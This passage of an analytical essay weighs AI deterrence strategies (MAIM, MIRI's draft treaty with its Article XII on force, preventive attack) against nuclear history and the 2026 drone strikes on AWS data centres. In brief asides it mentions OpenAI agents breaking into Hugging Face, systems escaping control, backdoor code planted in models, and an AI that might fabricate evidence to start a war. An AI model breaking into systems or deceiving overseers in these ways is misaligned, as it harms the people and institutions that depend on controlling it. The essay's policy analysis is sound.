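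This last measure fits badly with another part of the same strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that people who favour MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But if Chinese intelligence can break into a laboratory's systems, others may be able to as well.

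### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it, and recommended that governments build on this behaviour to make it safer. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether the Hendrycks paper was making a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney later separated the two and put numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

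| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that all this slows AI by six months or more. But by his own definition of the second step, the chance of a six-month delay from attacks is 70 per cent × 60 per cent, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the attacks cause this delay and the United States also gives in. The three estimates are one researcher's guesses, and the product is sensitive to them. It would range from 15 to 39 per cent if each were ten percentage points lower or higher.

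There is some evidence against the prediction. In an April 2025 essay, MIRI asked why, if states were so ready to use threats or sabotage, none were visible yet apart from export controls. About a year later, Michael Mazarr of RAND suggested an answer in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which no decisive defeat is approaching. However, successful covert sabotage would leave little public trace, and governments might change their minds quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

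The recommendation could be right even if the prediction is wrong, because governments could create a system of threats that would not arise by itself. The recommendation still depends on whether the threats would deter anyone.

### Acting before the weapon exists

Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to act before its rival has superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They object to critics who fault MAIM for lacking a secure second strike, since it doesn't rely on one. But the difference matters even if MAIM isn't judged against nuclear deterrence.

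| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | A judgment that a project is becoming dangerous |
| **Response** | Retaliation with weapons that survive | Sabotage, which may fail |
| **Cost to the target** | Its cities | Its AI project, perhaps only for a time |

A government with a secure second strike can wait when the evidence is unclear, because it can still retaliate later. Under MAIM, waiting could be fatal, since a rival that finishes its superintelligence may be impossible to stop. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay able and ready to strike first.

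Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in 2025 that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply to the most dangerous methods, above all recursion. A country that avoids those methods would keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would have something to lose by defying the threat.

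Their reply works, but how well it works depends on the size of the prize. Let M be the value of the AI a country can safely keep, G the value of superintelligence, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds and destroys both. A country that goes for superintelligence expects (1 − s) × G, and one that holds back gets M. The threat deters it only if

s > 1 − M / G.

If M is 20 and G is 100 (numbers chosen for illustration), sabotage must have more than an 80 per cent chance of success. If M is still 20 but G is 1,000, the chance must be more than 98 per cent. In the case that the RAND critics describe, M is zero, and only sabotage that is certain to succeed would be enough.

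This is also the strongest version of the claim that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing course alone. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring almost unlimited wealth and power will gamble on building it whenever sabotage might fail. Two things can restore the equilibrium. One is a threat to impose a loss beyond that of the project itself. If that loss is another 100, a 40 per cent chance of sabotage and punishment is enough in the first example. But this raises the threat to the fifth step of the ladder, and MIRI's essay warns that punishment is more likely to cause escalation than denial, which only makes the project fail.

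The other is fear of one's own system. A government that isn't sure it could control a superintelligence might value the finished project at 40 instead of 100, and then a 50 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. The threat therefore works best on governments that are worried about AI, and worst on a government sure its engineers have solved the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja would add that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

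### Where the line is and who can see it

AI research has no obvious line like the one nuclear deterrence relies on. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a country could therefore use salami tactics, advancing in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. The problem is worse if the work is already under way, because the threat must then make the country stop, which Schelling called compellence, rather than just deter it from starting.

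Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a usable line, since thousands of AI systems designing their successors without people would be hard to mistake for ordinary research. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. MIRI's essay argues that this line is much too late, because improvement towards recursion is continuous, a model trained to be good at programming will also be good at AI research, and a model can become considerably more capable after its training ends. Later events support the first of these points, since neither OpenAI's turn towards recursive self-improvement nor the acceleration that Amodei described came with a date on which anyone could say that a line had been crossed. The essay would draw the line earlier, at things that are easier to count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations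 of computing power, although this would also delay useful AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The example is fair, but Wildeford and Delaney use the same policy against MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid from China, it probably also protects the data centres that run on the grid.

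The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress, wherever they set the threshold for sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest to count, but new algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when its R1 model surprised American officials and developers by performing so well with comparatively few resources. Work spread over a dozen laboratories is also harder to follow than work in one, and spies sent to measure a rival's progress could steal its technology.

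Arnold distinguishes missing a real breakthrough from attacking over an imaginary one. The second mistake may be much more common than intelligence officers expect. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. If it is, spies notice nine times in ten, and if it isn't, they raise a false alarm one time in ten. Only about 16 per cent of alarms would then be real. Better spying would help, but even if spies raised a false alarm only one time in fifty, about half of alarms would still be false.

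Each side also knows the other has this problem. Arnold describes a spiral in which a government attacks first because it thinks its rival believes it is close to superintelligence and will attack. Rehman and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would make mistakes rarer. A government that had never heard of MAIM might also panic at a false alarm, but officials who have promised to sabotage a dangerous project, and have prepared the means, are more likely to act on one. Inspections are also hard to start. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it cannot yet see.

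### Who would dare to do it

For the threat to be credible, a government must be able to carry it out and willing to accept the consequences. The RAND critics think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is much more vulnerable. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that it's hard to put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security. Only a few suppliers make the best chips, so a powerful state could cut off supplies for months or years.

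The two sides are partly talking about different targets. An attacker would need to hit a great many sites to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but might need to hit only a few to stop a single training run. If the run can move elsewhere, the attacker would need to hit more.

Willingness to strike is the harder problem. Suppose a government counts living under the winner of the race as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 400. It thinks its alarm has an even chance of being right and its strike an even chance of working. Striking then prevents an expected loss of 25 (half of half of 100), which is worthwhile only if the chance of the strike causing a nuclear war is below about 6 per cent. If the alarm has only a 16 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier example, the limit falls to about 2 per cent. Chinese leaders who used numbers like these might spy and sabotage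 but stop well short of firing missiles at American soil.

The ladder is supposed to make such a leap unnecessary. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, governments already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them, and small attacks could show how seriously a government takes a project before it does anything drastic. This is close to Schelling's idea of raising a shared risk in steps. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, since a developer who expects to be attacked has a reason to hold back. That is true when the sabotage is intended to make a project fail, but a warning only works if the target knows who is warning it and what would make the attacks stop. A government therefore has to give up anonymity to bargain, even though the lower steps of the ladder are safest when it stays anonymous.

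Deterrence may also be less mutual than hoped. A country with a strong AI industry has something to lose if others retaliate in kind, but Russia has much less. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others, because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country that can't compete might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. They think their measures would reduce this danger of the race, but threats against Russian data centres would do little to reduce it.

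### How much time Stuxnet bought

The best-known case of sabotage against a strategic technology is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at destructive speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, after it had done most of its damage.

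According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet probably affected 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The Institute for Science and International Security similarly estimated in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. The length of the delay is much less certain. In 2012 David Sanger reported in The New York Times that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, but that some experts were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Losing 11 per cent of the machines would by itself make a year's enrichment take only about six weeks longer. For the delay to reach 18 months, Stuxnet must also have caused a lot of confusion or held up the plant's expansion. By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, twice as many as before the damage. The agreement it signed in 2015 required it to remove about two-thirds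 of them.

AI training might recover more easily. Developers watch a model's performance closely while they train it and can go back to the last good copy if something goes wrong, so corrupting a run may cost only the work done since that copy. Destroying hardware takes longer to repair. If training speed is proportional to the number of working chips and the developer can't replace any, a run that should take six months would take:

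| Share of chips destroyed | Length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6.7 months | about 3 weeks |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 18 months |
| 90% | 60 months | 4.5 years |

An attacker would have to destroy most of the chips to delay a project by years, and a well-funded developer would keep replacing them. MIRI's essay doubts that a worm could do that much damage, because different organisations run different hardware and could switch off the power when they noticed the attack. The essay also reports that American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in two tabletop exercises about AI. The sabotage slowed both sides, but the author had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development, and acknowledges that the sample is limited.

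Delaney describes a subtler form of sabotage, in which China could plant hidden code in an American model or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use that model in its armed forces, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. The doubt could remain even after any repairs were finished. But the American government would probably train another model if it couldn't trust the first.

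A short delay may still matter a great deal if the aim is to win. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so destroying half the chips behind one American training run could change who leads. The country in second place therefore has a reason to sabotage the leader and continue its own project. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China did this, and thinks China would more likely have to offer to restrain itself as well. A six-month delay would also give time to negotiate, but it is of little use to someone who wants superintelligence never to arrive.

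### Drones over the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. Iran was retaliating against Israel and Gulf states with American military bases after the United States and Israel attacked it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires did more damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these don't stop drones.

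At first the effects were small. AWS divides its network into 39 regions, each with at least three separate groups of data centres called availability zones, so that others can take over if one fails. AP found the disruption localised and limited, unlike earlier software failures that had spread around the world. AWS told its customers to move their work elsewhere, and most did. Then in April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole region went offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. AWS promised its Bahraini customers a further update in early 2027.

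At least some of this was deliberate. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain days after warning that it could target American companies, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states are capable of this kind of sabotage. A medium-sized power used drones to put data centres out of action for more than six months, and one of the world's richest companies could not restore them in that time. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) adds that data centres built for AI are larger and easier targets than the cloud facilities that Iran hit. AI data centres may also be harder to do without, since a company can move a website to another country much more easily than a training run that needs a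 vast number of chips working together.

Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence about whether a threat of sabotage would deter a superintelligence project. Iran was already at war, had no nuclear weapons and hit buildings in small neighbouring countries. It was retaliating for an attack, and there is no sign that it wanted to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia would be a far bigger step. Most customers of the AWS data centres that were hit had moved their data before the second zone failed, which is what the sceptics would expect.

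The Emirati reaction is awkward for MAIM. The UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and is considering spreading it over several sites, putting parts underground and making buildings resistant to blasts, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. These are sensible precautions against Iranian drones, but they would also make the project harder to sabotage if it ever became dangerous, and a rival would find it hard to tell whether the builders meant to guard against drones or sabotage. MAIM requires governments to leave their most valuable industrial sites exposed, which is harder to justify now that some have been bombed.

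### Whether to build on it

Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM could escalate into a nuclear war, it could lead to a negotiated slowdown, or China could do nothing while the United States builds superintelligence alone. If a slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 80 per cent, and a nuclear war would be as bad as losing control of AI, MAIM would be the better choice as long as its risk of nuclear war was below 37.5 per cent. If the slowdown raised the chance of solving alignment only to 55 per cent, the limit would be about 9 per cent. The first limit would fall to 22 per cent for someone who valued a future shared with China at only four-fifths of an American-led one. People who have the same view of war can therefore disagree about MAIM because they expect different results from a few more years of safety research.

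Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could refuse the bargain and instead threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines or an agreed escalation ladder.

Mazarr wants to drop the threats. He expects superintelligence to come in many steps, faster in some fields than in others, and thinks new inventions will still take years to test and manufacture. If so, no country would gain absolute dominance in a single moment, and there would be nothing worth starting a war to prevent. The more likely danger is a series of separate shocks, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen or a system escaping control, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

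He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together on dangers that both fear. The United States would spend heavily on intelligence about AI progress and on its own AI, so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to hurt by protecting infrastructure, preparing to operate through disruption, and dispersing, hiding and hardening its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), makes a similar proposal, also modelled on the Cold War. Missiles became safer to own once they could survive an attack, and Frelinger and Mueller hope the same is true of an AI industry.

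Whether this is better than MAIM depends mostly on how suddenly AI improves. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, threats of sabotage would add a risk of war and prevent very little. He admits that everything could change if one clear threshold appeared and a government expected to be defeated. In that case, dispersed and hardened data centres would protect whoever was about to cross the threshold. A data centre that can survive a foreign strike would also be harder for outsiders to shut down if its owner lost control of the system running there, whereas a missile that survives an attack stays in its silo until somebody launches it.

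## Preventive attack and the acceptance of nuclear risk to stop AI

Supporters of MAIM want rivals to deter each other from building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI for more than twenty years, wants the major powers to ban it jointly and use force against anyone who defies the ban. He accepts that this could create some risk of nuclear war, because he thinks everyone will die otherwise.

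### What Yudkowsky proposed

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everybody on Earth would die. He proposed shutting down all large clusters of AI chips, stopping all large training runs and capping the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall as training methods improved, and governments and armies would get no exemption. Countries would track every AI chip sold and sign agreements to stop the prohibited work from moving abroad.

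He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats, he argued, should make clear that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

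Yudkowsky did not propose using nuclear weapons. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he accuses opponents of inventing a quotation about "nuking datacenters" and says a conventional missile would be enough if diplomacy failed. The nuclear risk comes from possible retaliation. His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the United States and China should say that they were terrified and would destroy the building unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for its leaders, but he would go ahead with the strike despite that risk.

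This threat is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war over Berlin, because the first step is a conventional air raid. Yudkowsky wants governments to state the threat bluntly and well in advance. He cites one historical view that Hitler read Britain's polite warnings about Poland in 1939 as weakness.

He restated the case with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would kill everyone, and that only an international halt can prevent it. In MIRI's online supplement to the book, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they expect that leaders who understood the danger would willingly sign a ban out of fear for their own lives. If a state was determined to continue anyway, they think signatories might have to use military force. They would accept "even war, if a non-compliant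 nation chooses to escalate".

### The draft treaty

MIRI has also drafted the agreement it has in mind, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, though its staff stress that they are not experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses. Signatories would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about 20 times that many. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to a new international agency. If a majority of the agency's 15-member council agreed, a signatory would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the agency's council but no veto.

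Article XII, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. A signatory could act on credible evidence that anyone, including a country that had never signed, was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. The attack would have to be proportionate and a last resort, and could not be a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker would publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the other signatories would promise not to retaliate.

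MIRI's governance team thinks a treaty could be enforced mainly by controlling chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore cut off outsiders' supply of hardware. But the team admits that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other countries that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the treaty and race too.

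Article XII would leave a lot to the attacker's judgment. A single signatory could decide to strike, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. The attacker would not have to prove what the target intended, because signatories would presume that unauthorised work above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. The promise not to retaliate would bind only signatories, but the most dangerous target would be a nuclear power outside the treaty.

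MIRI bases the legal case on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this allows a state to strike first even when enemy troops are massing on its border, and a strike on a data centre under construction would be much harder to justify.

### Lawful force and private violence

In the spring of 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and some people blamed those who warn that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and gave two reasons for treating state enforcement differently.

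The first is that force under a good legal system is predictable, so people can avoid it by learning and obeying the law. Nobody can plan around an unknown number of attackers with their own rules. The second is that private violence would not achieve its aim. Other people would replace a dead or frightened executive, and other companies would buy the chips that a ruined company had ordered. He argues that if somebody shut down 5 per cent of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later.

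His second argument also limits which attacks states can justify. Bombing one data centre achieves little if others can continue the same work, so Yudkowsky defends airstrikes only to protect a ban that already works. His proposal would not support an American attack on Chinese data centres today, while American companies keep building more capable models.

### Counting the expected deaths

Suppose that attacking a data centre carries a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people, or 250 million expected deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive, so the risk is worth taking only if the attack cuts the chance of extinction by more than 250 million/8 billion, or about 3 percentage points.

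Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would kill roughly five billion people. Most would die from famine, after smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. Other scientists think there would be less smoke. A war with North Korea would probably kill far fewer people. If it killed 20 million, the same 5 per cent risk would mean a million expected deaths, and cutting the risk from AI by about a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough to offset them.

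It is harder to say how much an attack would reduce the risk of extinction. An attack prevents extinction only if the attackers are right about what the project is, the project would otherwise have killed everyone, the strike works, and nobody else can build the same thing later. The table multiplies invented estimates of these four probabilities for each of three people, then calculates each person's critical risk for a war that would kill 5 billion.

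| | Convinced | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The alarm is right** | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| **The project would cause extinction** | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| **The strike works** | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| **Nobody else builds it** | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| **Cut in extinction risk** | 48 points | 2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| **Critical risk of nuclear war** | 77% | 4% | 1% |

The convinced person should attack even if nuclear war is more likely than not. The worried person thinks the project has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, which would make it the most dangerous project in history, but should still not accept a 5 per cent risk of war to stop it.

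Yudkowsky could fairly object that these sums are for an actual strike, while a clear threat is meant to make strikes unnecessary. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that governments would have to carry out the threat, the risk of war would fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent. To be worth that risk, the policy would have to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.3 percentage points. But this assumes that the threat itself does not provoke anyone.

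The answer also depends on whether future generations count. Humanity might recover from a nuclear war that left 3 billion survivors, but not from extinction. If one counts 800 billion people who might live later, the necessary cut in extinction risk falls from 3 percentage points to 0.03. But nuclear war could also end humanity for good. If there were a one-in-ten chance of that, the necessary cut would rise to about 0.5 points, which even the sceptic's estimates just exceed.

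So counting future people makes the least difference to someone already convinced, and could change the minds of the other two. It also makes the calculation easier to abuse. With enough future lives counted, a tiny, unverifiable reduction in risk can outweigh hundreds of millions of expected deaths among people alive now, many of them in countries that had no say in the decision.

### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

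American and British thinkers made similar arguments about the atomic bomb. In 1948 Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war. He saw three possibilities: a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. He hoped that Soviet leaders would give way and accept international control of atomic energy. By 1958 he preferred communist domination to nuclear war, and in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had been prepared for Soviet leaders to call the bluff.

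The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was less willing to wait. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life*, when others spoke of bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he asked why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he asked why not one. He was sure war was coming, so he thought waiting would only strengthen the enemy. His reasoning resembles Tan's model of the AI race, in which waiting is pointless because the rival is certain to act.

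NSC-68, a secret strategy review for President Truman, rejected preventive war in April 1950. It argued that an American attack would do great damage but probably would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". That September the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week.

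The idea of preventive war returned under Eisenhower. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force Americans to consider whether their "duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best moment. His administration had formally rejected preventive war by the end of 1954.

Restraint led to four decades of nuclear standoff, including the Cuban missile crisis, and to the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 without the war von Neumann had expected. As with Cuba, survival doesn't prove that the risk was small, but von Neumann, for all his intelligence, had been certain of catastrophe and turned out to be wrong.

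### China's programme in 1963 and 1964

The United States considered preventive attack again when China was close to building its first nuclear bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American planners studied sabotage, air strikes and raids by agents from Taiwan.

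Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the political damage and military risk of an attack. He also doubted that the United States could find all the important sites. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and on 16 October China tested its bomb.

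In late August, American intelligence analysts had wrongly judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the debris showed that China had used uranium. Bombers sent to destroy the supposed source of plutonium could have left the plant that supplied the uranium intact.

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. China has expanded its arsenal quickly in recent years, to about 600 warheads by 2025, so the American decision not to attack did not remove the danger. But an attack in 1964 would at best have delayed China's nuclear program by a few years, and it might have made a lasting enemy of a country whose agreement any AI treaty now needs.

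Yudkowsky can reply that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb because China's leaders wanted to survive, and that nobody could deter a misaligned superintelligence in the same way. If he is right, the precedents are little help in judging how dangerous it is to wait, but they are still useful evidence about how well governments can identify a target and predict what an attack would achieve.

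MIRI offers a more recent precedent, the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It shows that governments sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the strike resolved so little that the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 may even have backfired. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that it led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme aimed more directly at a bomb.

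### Would states attack an AI programme?

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, have studied when governments might launch a preventive attack for their own reasons, without a treaty. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the variables that make such an attack more or less tempting and applies them to AGI. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

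That finding fits the nuclear cases, since Russell and von Neumann first made their arguments while only the United States had the bomb. A state that already has AGI knows how valuable the technology is and may hope it offers some protection against retaliation. A state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would have to risk war over a forecast. The finding also points to the danger of an attacker that wants to keep superintelligence for itself, which Yudkowsky's plan is not designed to address.

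Leaders' beliefs about AI also affect the odds of war. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the RAND work that if war is more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, then people who explain the technology to them may be making war more likely. He wrote that most people's instinct is that leaders should know, but he didn't think this fully answered the problem.

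MIRI has a partial answer, because what leaders have reason to do depends on whom they think superintelligence will obey. Leaders who think it will obey whoever builds it have a reason to attack a rival's project and continue their own, while those who think it will obey nobody have a reason to stop both. But a briefing meant to convince leaders that superintelligence will obey nobody could easily convince them that it will obey its builder.

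Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about losing control of AI but less likely to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would eliminate a rival's programme, and the two countries furthest ahead both have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

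They also worry that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because so many advanced chips are made there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is especially plausible if the country about to succeed can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. A verified halt on both sides would make that promise unnecessary, which is a good argument for a treaty even for people who think superintelligence could be controlled.

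### Escalation, false alarms and false certainty

North Korea is a convenient example for Yudkowsky because it is weak and both superpowers would be on the same side. If China instead gave the United States six months to close its leading AI companies or see their data centres bombed, the Americans would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite further demands. They might also hide their data centres and speed up their work. MIRI's plan avoids this only as long as both superpowers stay in the treaty. Either could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that year and would remain open to attack afterwards. A superpower that had changed its mind about the danger would probably refuse those terms.

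The danger of escalation is greatest when the target doesn't share the attacker's fears. MIRI concedes that some state might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if its leaders saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Five per cent was also the median estimate AI researchers gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 2023 survey. Force would be needed against governments that believed such a figure, and they would probably see an airstrike as an attempt to keep them weak and retaliate.

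Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The treaty at least sets a clear threshold of 16 H100s, since inspectors can count chips. But that many chips fit in a few servers, and many people who exceeded the limit would have harmless aims, such as medical research. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that did not exist, although Iraq was under international inspection at the time. Somebody who wanted a war, or an AI system that would benefit from one, could also plant evidence of a secret cluster. An attacker could therefore risk nuclear war over a cluster that was harmless or did not exist.

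People who are certain that superintelligence is deadly can also overlook how much the case for an attack depends on whether bombing a particular building would prevent it. Suppose the convinced person in the table is right that the project would kill everyone, but has the worried person's chances of identifying it, destroying it and stopping others from rebuilding it. The attack would then reduce extinction risk by about 12 percentage points instead of 48. That still justifies a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, but not a 20 per cent risk.

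Inaction isn't safe under uncertainty either, and someone with the worried person's estimates has good reason to support inspections, sanctions and limits on chips, which carry much less risk of nuclear war than a preventive attack. He could accept most of MIRI's treaty but refuse to apply Article XII to a nuclear power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause like Article XII, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. But North Korea left that treaty and built a bomb, and if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the world could not survive even one such failure.

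## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The world has lived with North Korea's bomb for twenty years because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them. If MIRI is right, nobody could safely own a superintelligence for even a week. Many of the lessons people apply from nuclear history to AI depend on this difference. But some nuclear cases are much closer to AI than others. The danger that worried Teller in 1942 would have come from testing a bomb, with no enemy involved, so it resembles losing control of AI more than the Cuban missile crisis does.

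The last column below describes a system nobody has built yet, so several of its entries are forecasts.

| | Missile crisis, 1962 | Kahn's doomsday machine | Bomb project, 1942–45 | Race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What would cause the disaster** | Someone fires | An attack, or a fault in the machine | The first test | Building or running the system |
| **Who would suffer** | Both sides, and other countries through fallout and famine | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone if control fails, the losers if it holds |
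| **Can the loser retaliate?** | Yes | Yes, automatically | No | Yes, if its nuclear weapons still work |
| **Is there a visible line?** | Yes, the first nuclear explosion | Yes, explosions on home soil | Yes, the test | None that both sides accept |
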